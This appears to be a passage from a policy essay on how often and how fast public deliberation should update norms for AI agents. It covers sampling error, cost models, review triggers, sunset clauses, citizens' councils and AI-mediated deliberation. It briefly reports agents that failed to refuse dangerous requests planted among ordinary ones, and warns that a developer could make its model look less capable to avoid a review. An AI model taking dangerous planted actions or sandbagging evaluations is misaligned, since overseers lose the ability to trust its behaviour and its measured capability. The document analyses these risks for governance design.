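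These studies had small samples, concerned kidney allocation rather than agent permissions, and involved no deliberation. Still, if approving a mid-sized payment is as close a call for most people as the kidney cases were, about one person in five would give different answers on two occasions without changing their view. This estimate uses an average departure of 14% with the spread seen in the larger study, and assumes that each answer is independent. If a company interviewed the same people twice and 20% switched, that would then be no evidence that their views had changed. Boerstler and colleagues measured individuals, however, and in a large group switches in opposite directions partly cancel out.

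A new forum also brings different people, which adds sampling error. For two random samples of *n* people each, with a share *p* giving some answer, chance alone produces a difference larger than

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

only about one time in 20. With opinion evenly split, this gives the middle column below. The last column shows how large a true change has to be for two rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

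| People in each round | Difference needed to rule out chance (95% level) | True change detected four times in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 8.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |

The fall from 60% to 54% is not quite convincing with 500 people in each round. If about half of the Stanford forum's participants came from each country, a change within one country would have to reach about 9 points to be convincing. That is roughly the size of the largest national shift in opinion on whether AI has a positive impact in Meta's forum.

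These figures are optimistic for a deliberative forum. People who talk in the same small group influence each other, so ten of them provide less information than ten strangers. With groups of ten and a modest correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, the threshold for 500 people rises from 6.2 to about 7.5 points. If a forum asks 20 questions, on average about one will cross the 95% line by chance.

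Even a difference too large for chance could reflect new facts rather than new values. A second round could tell these apart by giving half its participants the original briefing and the other half an updated one. A difference between the halves would show the effect of the new facts, and a difference between the original-briefing half and the first round would suggest that values had changed. Splitting the participants makes these comparisons less precise. With 500 people in each round, a difference would have to be about 9 percentage points between the halves, or about 7.6 between the original-briefing half and the first round, to be too large for chance. Participants may also know the new facts from their own lives, and giving them the original briefing would not remove that knowledge.

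### What repeated surveys show

CIP's Global Dialogues come closest to a regular international survey on these questions. Round 9 asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would like their communities to make decisions. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, while 49.7% chose one that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. More people accepted limited delegation, with 26.6% willing to let an AI represent their arguments and 9.5% willing to send one to a meeting in their place.

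These answers are about civic life and may not carry over to an agent that buys groceries. CIP also says the survey is not nationally representative. Participants were recruited through an online service, and 67% were under 35. The sampling arithmetic above assumes random samples, so it would understate the uncertainty in this survey.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) suspects that attitudes to delegation may change over time, but its Round 9 results come from a single point in time and can't show whether they have. Comparing them with an earlier round, which dealt directly with trust in agents and the trade-off between oversight and effort, wouldn't measure change because the two rounds covered different topics. CIP also found that the amount of oversight people want often depends on whether their society leans towards trusting institutions or technology, so a round with more participants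 from Asia and fewer from Europe could appear to show a change of opinion when only the mix of countries had changed.

It is unclear whether any national tracking survey from 2025 or 2026 has repeated the same question about agents with comparable samples often enough to measure drift. If support for approval fell by two points a year, even an annual survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people would need three years to show a drop larger than chance could easily explain.

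## Deciding when to ask the public again

If support for approval drifts that slowly, a round every few months would mostly measure noise, but waiting three years for a clear drop would leave agents following a rule that people chose for much weaker agents.

Organisers can fix the dates of public input rounds in advance, collect input continuously, or name review triggers, which are events that open a new round, such as a measured capability or a type of incident. No study has compared these options for AI norms, so the case for each rests on simple models and on experience from engineering, economics and law.

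### A simple model of the interval

This model is only illustrative, because nobody has measured its inputs for AI norms. Suppose each round costs *K* and brings the norm fully up to date. The norm then starts to go out of date, and the harm it does per month grows by *c* every month. If organisers hold a round every *T* months, the harm rate climbs from zero to *cT* before each round, so it averages *cT*/2. The cost of the round, spread over the interval, adds *K*/*T*. The average monthly cost is therefore

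K/T + cT/2

Frequent rounds make the first term large and rare rounds make the second term large. The total is lowest at

T = √(2K/c)

If *K* = 300 units of harm and *c* = 25 units per month squared (the monthly harm rises by 25 units each month), the best interval is √24 months, or about 4.9. The average total harm, including *K*, is then about 122 units a month. If *c* quadruples to 100, the best interval halves to about 2.4 months, so a norm that goes out of date four times as fast should get rounds only twice as often.

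The inputs are invented, so 4.9 months is not a recommendation. But the cost curve is fairly flat around its lowest point, so rough estimates are still useful. An interval that is double or half the best one raises the average cost by only 25%, so organisers can misjudge *c* by a factor of four and still do reasonably well. In this example, the average cost of a yearly round is 43% higher than that of the best schedule, and the average cost of a round every two years is about two and a half times as high.

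### What the adoption delay does

So far the model assumes that agents follow a new norm as soon as people have chosen it. With an adoption delay of *L* months, the norm is already *L* months old on the day it takes effect. The average cost becomes

K/T + cT/2 + cL

The new term doesn't contain *T*, so the best interval is still 4.9 months, and asking more often can't remove the loss from the delay. The eleven-month delay since the Stanford forum would add 275 units a month, more than twice the total of everything else in the example. With a round every 4.9 months, organisers would also have held two more rounds before agents acted on the first.

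Harm may accelerate if it depends on what agents can do. Suppose the monthly harm is proportional to how much time horizons have grown since people stated their views:

a × (2^(t/d) − 1)

Here *t* is the age of those views in months and *d* is the doubling time. With *d* = 4 and *a* = 144, harm starts out growing at the same 25 units per month squared and then speeds up.

| Adoption delay | Best interval, steady growth | Monthly cost | Best interval, accelerating growth | Monthly cost |
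| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.9 months | 122 | 3.9 months | 139 |
| 4 months | 4.9 months | 222 | 2.9 months | 334 |
| 12 months | 4.9 months | 422 | 1.6 months | 1,373 |

When growth is accelerating, a longer delay in adopting a norm shortens the best interval between rounds, because harm is already climbing steeply by the time the norm takes effect. But asking more often helps much less than adopting the norm faster. With a twelve-month delay, cutting the interval from 3.9 to 1.6 months reduces the cost by about 13%, while cutting the delay to four months reduces it by about 76%. A company that can fund either more rounds or faster adoption should fund faster adoption first.

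For some norms, such as a rule that assumes the user is watching, the harm levels off instead. If it has already levelled off when the norm takes effect, a longer delay makes the best interval between consultations longer. How fast harm grows is an empirical question for each norm, so a single interval for the whole set will be too short for some norms and too long for others.

### Waiting for a threshold instead of a date

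Asking the public at fixed intervals ignores how much has changed. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, studied the alternative of acting only when an error reaches a threshold. They considered a randomly drifting quantity whose variance grows by one unit per unit of time, and a controller that can reset the quantity to zero.

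If the controller resets the quantity every *h* units of time, the variance climbs from zero to *h* between resets and averages *h*/2. If it waits until the quantity is a distance *d* from zero in either direction, resets come *d*² apart on average, and the variance is *d*²/6. When *d*² equals *h*, both controllers reset equally often on average, but the error variance with the threshold is *h*/6, one third of the *h*/2 with fixed dates. Fixed dates do worse because some resets correct errors that are still small, while others come too late for errors that grew quickly.

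The two engineers continued the comparison in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems* (2002). According to *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026), later researchers proved that a threshold is the best rule for this kind of drift when the average number of measurements is limited and the estimate stays fixed between measurements.

For a norm, this would mean that fixed dates need three times as many rounds as a threshold to stay equally close to what the public wants. In practice the threshold's advantage would be smaller, because what the public wants keeps drifting during an adoption delay. A delay of *L* months adds *L* to the variance under both schedules. If rounds are six months apart on average and the delay is eleven months, the variance is 11 + 3 = 14 with fixed dates and 11 + 1 = 12 with a threshold, so the ratio falls from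 3 to about 1.2.

The advantage can also shrink when one round has to correct many norms. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (2017) proves that for *n* randomly drifting quantities, the ratio lies between 1 + 2/*n* and 3. For 20 norms, the guaranteed minimum is only 1.1. The ratio approaches 3 when one quantity causes nearly all the cost. A trigger therefore suits a single fast-moving norm, such as approval for payments, better than an entire constitution.

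The more serious problem is that the threshold controller must observe the drift continuously and at no cost. A norm's drift is how far out of date it is, and the only way to measure that properly is to hold a round. A trigger based on drift would therefore cost as much as the rounds it was meant to avoid.

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a shop pays whenever it changes a price and may also have to pay to find out what the right price is. In *State-Dependent Pricing under Infrequent Information*, Bonomo, Carvalho and Garcia (2010) found that if information is free and continuous, the shop should change its price only when the price is off by more than a set amount. If the shop has to pay for information and the price change together, it should do both at fixed intervals. If it can pay for them separately, it should combine the two rules, choosing the date of the next review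 based on how far off the price looked at the last one.

Public opinion resembles the joint cost, because the same round of deliberation both measures what people want and produces the new norm. Facts about agents are more like separate information, because a laboratory can measure error rates or test a new capability without convening anybody. This is only an analogy, but it supports using fixed dates to catch changes in opinion and triggers to catch changes in the facts.

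Bonomo and colleagues also considered a shop that always sees part of the information. It can adjust its prices between full reviews using that part alone, as firms in Brazil, Israel and Chile did in the 1980s when they tied prices to general inflation. The number in an approval rule could move the same way between rounds.

### Expiry dates in law

Lawmakers often schedule a review with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) shows that the practice is old. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would regularly force Congress to debate the army and give opponents a chance to alert the public. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without an expiry date the president or a single chamber could block a law's repeal. A company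 that likes an existing norm could similarly block its review by never commissioning another round of public deliberation.

Gersen argues that temporary laws are most useful when the first decision is likely to be wrong, because they force a second decision with better information. When the first decision is probably right, they mostly add work. The approval norm fits the first case fairly well, since the people who chose it were considering the agents of late 2025. But Gersen also warns that legislators may scrutinise a law less carefully because it is temporary. In the late 1970s, many US states required regular sunset reviews of their agencies. The reviews took a lot of administrative work and had few clear benefits, and they soon fell out of favour.

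Kysar (2011) goes further and disputes that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Her objection would apply to a company that renewed its norms each year simply by signing off on them. It applies less to an expiry date that requires a new round of public deliberation with updated briefings, because that round produces the information.

*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) tested whether people accept laws they dislike more readily when the laws are temporary. The study randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read a law with no sunset clause, a standard sunset clause, or a clause that depended on an evaluation of the law, which is close to a review trigger. The clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but had no such effect on conservatives reading liberal ones. Disagreements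 about AI agents may not follow party lines, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that an expiry date will make a norm's opponents more willing to accept it.

The rule that applies after a norm expires may matter more than the expiry date. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal of temporary laws and finds that renewal depends on the permanent policy that applies if the law lapses, and on whether key legislators can accept that policy. If an expired approval norm left the decision to the company, a company that wanted fewer prompts could simply wait for the norm to expire. If its agents instead lost permission to make payments at all, it would hurry to hold a new round of public deliberation.

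### A council with dates and a trigger

The most detailed proposal for AI norms, Frazier's People's AI Constitution Council, combines both kinds of schedule. The council's 100 citizens would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions for companies seeking federal contracts, from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 signatures.

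The chosen constitutions would stay in force for two years, and the next Council could keep, amend or replace them. In the meantime, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US federal body, would test models trained on each constitution. If the models' capabilities advanced beyond what a constitution covered, CAISI could reconvene the Council and suggest amendments.

At the recent pace, time horizons would grow 64-fold over a two-year term, so the Council would rely heavily on the trigger. It could respond quickly, because its members would already be in place and know the subject. In the forums whose dates are known, preparation took at least four months.

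The weak point of Frazier's proposal is how much discretion it gives CAISI. It sets no threshold for deciding that a text has become inadequate and no deadline for reconvening the Council. CAISI would also help compile the briefings and could draft the amendments, so one agency would influence when the citizens met, what they knew and which changes they considered.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) deals with discretion more directly, ranking arrangements from Level 0, where a company or government decides alone, to Level 5. At Level 1, the organisation consults people when it wants to and interprets the results itself, which describes the Stanford forum well. At Level 4, the organisation commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a stated condition is met. At Level 5, democratic bodies also control the conditions. The paper also allows for decisions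 that bind for two years or until a model passes a particular benchmark, which would give a norm both an expiry date and a trigger.

### Who controls the trigger

A developer has the best data on its own agents, including how often they make mistakes and how often users reject their requests. It also has a reason not to report numbers that would reopen debate on a norm that suits it. An outside evaluator has less of a conflict of interest but may lack access, and its tests can stop giving reliable results. A trigger set at a time horizon of 32 hours would be no use today, because METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours.

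Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, propose a federal commission that would compare models' reasoning with that of representative public panels. They suggest protecting the commission by limiting any party to a bare majority of the seats, giving members staggered six-year terms, and letting the government remove them only for cause. The test cases would stay secret until the test so that companies couldn't train their models on them.

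Secret cases would also help with capability triggers, but not as much. A company taking Frazier and Reddie's test wants a high score, whereas one trying to avoid a review wants its model to look less capable. It could submit the model late or test it without the tools that customers will use.

A developer could also improve its agents in small steps. If a trigger requires the time horizon to double from one model to the next, five successive 15% improvements will never set it off, even though together they double the horizon. The trigger should therefore compare each new model with the agents that people considered in the last round.

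Fixed dates have their own loophole, since a company can release a controversial feature the week after one public consultation and not face another until the next scheduled date. Holding an additional consultation whenever agents become able to take a new kind of action would close this loophole.

Triggers can also fire at a bad time. Gersen notes that people, including experts, often overestimate newly recognised risks, and suggests temporary laws, which allow immediate action while leaving time for an overreaction to fade. After a serious incident, a company could tighten its agents' permissions immediately and hold the public round two or three months later. Someone would have to set the date for that round at once, or the temporary restrictions could become permanent.

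Somebody can refuse to act on a trigger after it has fired. If the company has to approve the budget for each round, it can agree that the threshold has been crossed and then take six months to find the money. Paying for one extra round a year in advance, into an account the organisers control, would largely prevent this.

Even a well-designed trigger will miss events that nobody thought to name. Dharna and colleagues' collection of surprising AI behaviour includes systems that did things their developers had believed impossible. A petition could start a review when the trigger misses such an event, perhaps with the 100,000 signatures that Frazier would require for submitting a constitution. A fixed date would guarantee a review if the petition also failed.

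### Asking all the time

Continuous input would remove the need to choose dates. Rose wants institutions to make public input routine and to use AI tools that gather and act on opinion at a much larger scale. In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (2026), Frazier says one strength of AI constitutions is that developers can update them regularly as people's wishes change. According to *AI and Democratic Publics*, Hélène Landemore has speculated that AI could help large parts of the population take part in rolling mini-publics, groups of citizens that deliberate one after another. The essay objects that deliberation, though important, is only one part of a healthy democracy.

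A continuous process would give imprecise results at the current size of forums. Splitting 500 people into twelve monthly groups leaves about 42 in each, and a difference between two months would have to exceed 21 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Organisers could pool several months of answers to get a more precise result, but that result would be several months old on average. Monthly groups would still reveal a sudden large change, such as one following an accident in the news.

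Polls are cheaper and can be much larger. Because respondents don't learn about or discuss the issue, polls are a poor basis for writing a norm but a reasonable one for deciding whether to hold a round of deliberation. Continuous input also has a political weakness, because a company never has a set date on which it must accept or reject what people have asked for.

### What frequent rounds cost

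The cost *K* in the model should include participants' time and dropout as well as the organisers' budget. In Snohomish County, each resident gave about 40 hours, so a round every 4.9 months would take almost 100 hours a year from each member of a standing panel. People also drop out of repeated sessions. In the study by Boerstler and colleagues, more than a third of recruits answered too few questions to be counted. Those who stay may be those with the most free time or the strongest views.

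Drawing a fresh sample for every round avoids tiring participants, and Frazier and Reddie prefer it because nobody can fill a randomly selected panel with their own supporters. But each new sample has to be recruited and briefed. For Meta's forum, YouGov interviewed more than ten people for each one who took part. The outside experts who check the briefings are harder to replace than the participants, and they may check the fifth version less carefully than the first.

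Organisers with a fixed budget can hold more rounds only by spending less on each, probably with shorter briefings and less discussion. In the steady-growth example, halving the cost of a round lowers the average monthly cost from 122 to 87 units. This is worthwhile only if the norms that come out of the shallower discussion do less than about 36 units of extra harm a month, and nobody knows whether they would. Shallow discussion can also make a process weak, and Ovadya and colleagues warn against binding an organisation to the results of a weak process.

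Frequent changes also make agents harder to predict. A user who has learned that the agent asks before spending 50 dollars may stop watching smaller payments, and a new limit makes that habit unsafe. If adapting to each new norm costs users and companies another 300 units, *K* doubles and the best interval rises from 4.9 to 6.9 months.

A new round of public deliberation doesn't have to change the norm. *Optimal price setting with observation and menu costs* (Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, 2010) models a firm that decides at each price review whether to change its price and when to hold the next review. Surveys show that only a few reviews lead to a change. An AI company could likewise keep the old norm whenever the new result differs from the previous one by no more than chance would explain, so that users don't have to adapt to noise.

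### A mixed schedule for the approval norm

For the approval norm, a full round once a year is a sensible starting point. It would fall next in November 2026, a year after the Stanford forum met. This is longer than the 4.9 months in the example, but organisers who needed ten months for Meta's forum could hardly run two a year without cutting the discussion. Between the yearly rounds, any of these triggers would open a shorter session on approval alone:

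- Agents gain a kind of final action that the last briefing didn't cover, such as delegating a booking to another company's agent.
- Fewer than half of testers refuse a dangerous request planted among ordinary ones. In Anthropic's test only 13.6% refused, so this trigger would already have fired.
- A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people, repeated every six months, moves by more than 6 points. Chance alone would cause a shift that large less than once in a hundred comparisons.
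- 100,000 people sign a petition for a review.

An independent evaluator would run the tests and the poll, and the company would pay in advance for one extra session each year. If a trigger fired in the three months before the yearly round, organisers would bring that round forward instead of holding two.

The payment limit could change between rounds according to a formula the public had approved. A simple formula comes from solving the earlier condition for when asking is worthwhile for the amount at stake. The limit is then the cost of attention divided by the error rate and by the share of mistakes caught. With the same figures as before, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time should ask about payments above 20 dollars, and one that is wrong 0.1% of the time should ask only above 1,000. Participants might reasonably cap the limit at 200 dollars and also limit the daily total, so that an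 agent can't get around the limit with many small payments.

The second trigger would have to cover a flaw in the formula. When users stop reading prompts, they catch fewer mistakes, and the formula raises the limit. Those prompts have become less useful, but raising the limit puts nothing in their place. A fall in the share of mistakes caught should therefore freeze the limit and open a session on what should replace the prompts.

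The company could add safeguards at any time, such as an automated check, but it would need a new round of public deliberation before removing an approval requirement. If it missed the yearly round, the payment limit would stay where it was, however accurate its agents became. A company that wanted its agents to interrupt users less often would therefore have a reason to hold the round on time.

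## Making a round of deliberation faster

A review trigger achieves little if the session it calls for takes ten months to arrange. Organisers can shorten a round by keeping a standing body of citizens, letting AI draft the group's text, sending AI representatives to deliberate in people's place, or simulating the public. Each method leaves less of the work to people than the one before, and there is weaker evidence that its result still reflects what people want.

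### Standing citizens' bodies

The parliament of East Belgium, Belgium's small German-speaking region, set up the best-known standing body in 2019. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) describes a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, drawn by lot from former participants, who choose the topics and follow up on the results. For each topic, organisers recruit a separate assembly by lot to hear experts and write recommendations. Council members serve for 18 months. Under the original plan, a third of the members were replaced every six months, so newcomers always served alongside experienced members (Chwalisz, 2019).

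The permanent Council therefore sets the agenda but doesn't answer the questions. Because the law requires assemblies, there is no political fight over whether to hold one, but members still have to be recruited. According to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Bürgerdialog* (2025), the parliament drew about 2,000 names in April 2025 for its seventh assembly, on life in old age. The assembly's recommendations are dated November in the parliament's committee records. Seven months is quicker than the ten or eleven in Snohomish County, although the Council had already picked the topic before the names were drawn.

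The sessions themselves are no faster. OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy, says they take three weekends over three or four months. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* (2026) reports that a one-off assembly on AI and care in North Rhine-Westphalia took about as long, from April to June 2026.

Acting on the assemblies' recommendations slowed East Belgium down. The region first planned one to three assemblies a year. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Ostbelgien Model* that staff and Council members couldn't follow up on several sets of recommendations at once, so the parliament cut the number to about one a year. The sixth assembly filed its recommendations in November 2024, and the parliament completed the procedure 16 months later, in March 2026, according to the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss III*.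 Some recommendations may have taken effect sooner, since the procedure sets aside a year for implementation.

The follow-up does produce results, though. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* counts 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies that the parliament adopted in whole or in modified form, and committees must explain any they reject. No AI company has made a comparable commitment. In East Belgium, a later group has also changed an earlier group's answer. An assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, a subsequent group argued for a total ban, and the total ban took effect in 2025.

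Velghe and colleagues describe another problem that AI forums share. Lawmakers found that some early recommendations were too vague to turn into law and that others proposed measures that already existed. Organisers then encouraged citizens to explain their reasons, so that lawmakers could keep the intention when the wording didn't work. Reasons would also have helped with the approval norm, by showing whether participants mainly wanted safety or control.

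A standing body would save more time if its members answered the questions themselves, as Frazier's council of 100 citizens would, because they would need a briefing only on what had changed. But people who study AI agents for two years become less like the public they were drawn from, and companies know whom to lobby. One compromise is to recruit a pool of several thousand people in advance, give them a basic briefing, and draw a fresh panel from the pool for each round. Nobody seems to have tried this for AI norms.

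### AI mediation

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts statements that a group can agree on. Tessler and colleagues describe how it worked in the original trials, published in *Science* in 2024:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions, for example 32.
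3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and participants see the candidates that come out on top.
5. Participants rank these candidates themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions and criticisms, and participants rank those. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

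The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements in pairs. Suppose five people are choosing between "ask before every payment", "ask above 50 dollars" and "never ask". Two people rank them in that order, two rank them in the reverse order, and the fifth puts the 50-dollar limit first. Only one person ranks the limit first, but it beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, so it wins. When no statement beats all the others, the method uses the strength of the pairwise victories to pick a winner.

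A full cycle took a group of up to five people about 15 minutes per question. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes, and participants endorsed the machine's statements more. Groups were less divided afterwards. The main results held in a demographically representative British sample. Revised statements gave minority views somewhat more than their proportional weight, which some people would consider a benefit. However, the people who wrote the competing statements were playing the role of mediator, and the researchers were testing their own system, so the trials don't support the claim that the machine is better than human mediators.

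AI mediation could save most of the months that organisers spend on writing up, because the group leaves with a text it has voted on. That matters much more than the few minutes saved on mediation itself. With AI mediation, participants in the Stanford forum could have argued about whether accepting a calendar invitation counts as final, and voted on the wording, the same afternoon.

Participants in these trials never talked to each other, and the system did not inform them about the issues. Organisers would still have to prepare balanced briefings on an unfamiliar topic like delegation between agents. Participants could also misstate their opinions to pull the statement their way, and Tessler and colleagues concede that the effects are hard to predict.

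Larger groups are another open problem. Tessler and colleagues propose seating 1,000 people at 100 virtual tables of ten and finding a common statement at each table. The statements would then be combined ten at a time, and the ten results combined into one. People could check the text at every level. The idea is untested, and the researchers warn that seeking endorsement from a very large group may produce short, bland statements.

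Later work mostly concerns practical use. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports that the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. He warns that AI summaries tend to lose uncommon views. If 200 out of 10,000 comments concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may merge them into a general category or drop them. He mainly argues that public bodies lack the staff and audit rights to catch such errors, and that better software won't fix this.

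### AI representatives

An AI representative interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other representatives. People don't have to be free at the same time, or at all once the interview is over. The largest test so far comes from a team based mainly at Google DeepMind. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, recruited 746 Americans, not counting 68 who failed an attention check. Each participant divided a budget among four AI safety priorities three times, on random topics and in random order:

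- In direct discussion, the participant argued with four AI agents playing other people.
- With a representative, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then took that person's place in the discussion.
- In the single-AI process, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget by itself.

On a scale from 1 to 10, satisfaction averaged 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representatives and 6.1 for the single AI. Most people preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues also report how much of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion the representatives closed:

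share recovered = (representatives − single AI) / (direct discussion − single AI)

The result was 68% for satisfaction and 82% for fairness. The 68% comes from the questionnaire people filled in after each process. Applying the formula to the effect sizes reported for other measures in the study gives lower figures, about 58% when people compared all three processes at the end and 40% for the ratings they gave along the way. Representatives still beat the single AI on every measure, but "about two thirds" is a middle estimate from the study only if the lower figures are ignored.

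The comparison also leaves out discussion among real people, the process that matters most for deliberated norms. In the study, "direct discussion" meant one person talking with four machines. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to imagine how representatives would compare with a forum of real people, opinion split evenly.

Before involving people, the team ran 5,947 deliberations among agents representing invented personas, to see what gives a representative influence. They measured influence by how close the final budget came to the one the persona wanted:

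similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

If a persona wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80. Personas got more of what they wanted when they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state numbers. Speaking later in the discussion helped too. Telling the agent to be more analytical made no significant difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 gained more influence than those based on four competing models.

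These are bad properties for a system that writes norms, because people who learn the trick gain influence over those who don't, and people who can pay for a better model may too. Organisers could require the same model for everyone, randomise the speaking order and cap the length of messages. Anthis and colleagues suggest similar speaking budgets but haven't tested them. Four in five participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

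Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) opened a platform for AI representatives to the public and describe the results in *HABERMOLT*. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through open deliberations and joins those where it judges its memory good enough. It then writes an opinion, ranks the group statements that agents have proposed, and sometimes adds one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, which can change whenever someone joins or edits their agent's work.

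By the time of the report, the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than those they wrote after an interview on the topic, with average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649, where 1 is the highest possible. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap suggests that agents fill in missing views with whatever their model tends to produce.

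Users could correct their agents at any time and received a weekly email asking them to review an action. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. It seems more likely that most of the other 83 never looked at their agents' opinions than that they were satisfied with them. When a user corrects an agent's memory, opinions the agent has already submitted elsewhere don't change.

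Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two AI models as judges. The platform's own method produced the statements that best fitted the agents' views, but these scored only about 2 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a model told to be specific scored about 3 or 4. The test covered only ten deliberations, and the judges disagreed widely about how well the specific statements represented people. The trade-off between fitting people's views and being easy to act on is still plausible, and it means a fast process seeking broad agreement will tend to produce standards, and somebody would still have to write the rules.

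### Simulated publics

Simulation replaces human participants with a language model. An organiser asks the model to invent a varied group of people, gives it a briefing, and has it write out their discussion and votes. This takes minutes and can be repeated a thousand times.

Anthis and colleagues did almost that before their budget experiments. They ran 1,000 deliberations in which agents representing invented Americans wrote policies for governing swarms of AI agents. Some of the ideas were good, such as protecting an AI agent that reports another's misconduct, as human whistleblowers are protected. But every deliberation ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The team switched to dividing a budget because that task forced disagreement. Norms are written policies, so the simulated public failed to behave like a real one on the kind of task that updating norms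 requires.

Simulation is better suited to preparing for a deliberation than to forecasting what real people think, which the researchers never meant their personas to do. Organisers could use it to find confusing questions in a draft briefing, or to collect possible answers to the problem of forty purchases in one batch before real people decide among them. That might save a few weeks, and people would still cast all the votes.

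### What the savings add up to

The dated cases allow a rough comparison. It assumes that a one-off forum takes 4.5 months to prepare and 5.5 months to write up, as Meta's did, and that adoption takes another five months, as it did for the one principle from Collective Constitutional AI. It also relies on two optimistic guesses, that a standing panel would cut preparation to one month and that AI mediation would shorten the write-up to two weeks. The sessions themselves are short enough to ignore.

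| Method | Preparation | Writing up | Adoption | Age of people's views when agents act on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-off forum | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 10.5 |
| Standing panel | 1 | 5.5 | 5 | 10.5 |
| One-off forum with AI mediation | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Standing panel with AI mediation | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| AI representatives, interviewed six months earlier | 0 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Simulated public | 0 | 0 | 5 | Nobody stated any |

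A standing panel can meet sooner and with a more current agenda, but it doesn't shorten the adoption delay. AI mediation cuts that delay nearly in half, from 10.5 months to 5.5. If agents' time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.6-fold during the shorter delay, compared with 6.2-fold during the longer one.

The row for AI representatives is surprising. They can deliberate overnight, but the adoption delay starts when people state their views, which in this case is during the interview. If the interview is six months old, the views are slightly older than those from the slow forum. The process feels faster because people don't count the wait before deliberation.

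None of the methods shortens adoption. Once deliberation takes a day, the five months of adoption make up nearly the whole delay.

### Objections to the faster methods

The age of the interview matters most when an agent gains an ability that its user has never thought about. Someone who described their views on shopping agents in January has said nothing about agents that hire other agents, so the representative must extrapolate. Organisers could interview people again about the new ability, which would take each person minutes instead of a weekend. Low and colleagues' results support this, since topic interviews brought back some of the variety. But a quick interview about something unfamiliar collects a first reaction, and organisers again have to reach people and wait for them to respond.

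Representatives also carry the biases of the models they run on. Using many different models may not fix this, because agents that users ran outside Habermolt, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions just as similar to one another (0.747). Norms about AI agents add a conflict of interest, since a model's habitual opinions about how much freedom agents should have could end up in the rules for that same model and be presented as the public's views. Organisers could check for this by putting the same question to a few hundred randomly chosen people and comparing the answers. The check is worth doing, but it requires the human round that representatives were supposed to replace.

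A more basic worry is that speed removes the learning that makes deliberation worthwhile. Weinberg argues that the drive to process more input faster works against slow, reflective thinking. Some evidence from Anthis and colleagues is reassuring, because participants shifted their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after sending a representative, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion. But people's answers often vary when they are asked the same question twice, which may account for part of both shifts, so it is unclear how much reflects learning. A representative also can't report a change of mind that its user hasn't had yet. People in the Stanford forum became more open to risky uses as they deliberated, provided there were safeguards. Representatives built from interviews before the forum would have argued for their earlier, more wary position.

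Finally, people may not have chosen to be represented. Habermolt's users did choose it, and could withdraw any opinion, but they may not know about most of the deliberations their agents join. Someone who agrees to an interview about privacy hasn't thereby agreed to let an AI represent them on every later question. Only about a quarter of respondents in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey would let an AI represent their arguments, so a process built on AI representatives would probably leave most people out or enrol them against their wishes. Asking for consent on each topic, which is impossible with a simulated public because there is no one to ask, would prevent unwanted enrolment but leave even more people out.

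### A provisional round, then a confirming one

Organisers could use a fast round to choose a provisional norm and a slow one to confirm, amend or drop it. For instance, when agents start delegating bookings to other companies' agents, 200 people from a recruited pool could read a short briefing, deliberate with AI mediation and vote on the wording of a norm. The company could add the norm to its agents' instructions within days and retrain them only after the slow round confirmed it. With a month of preparation and two weeks to check the wording, the provisional norm could be in force in under two months.

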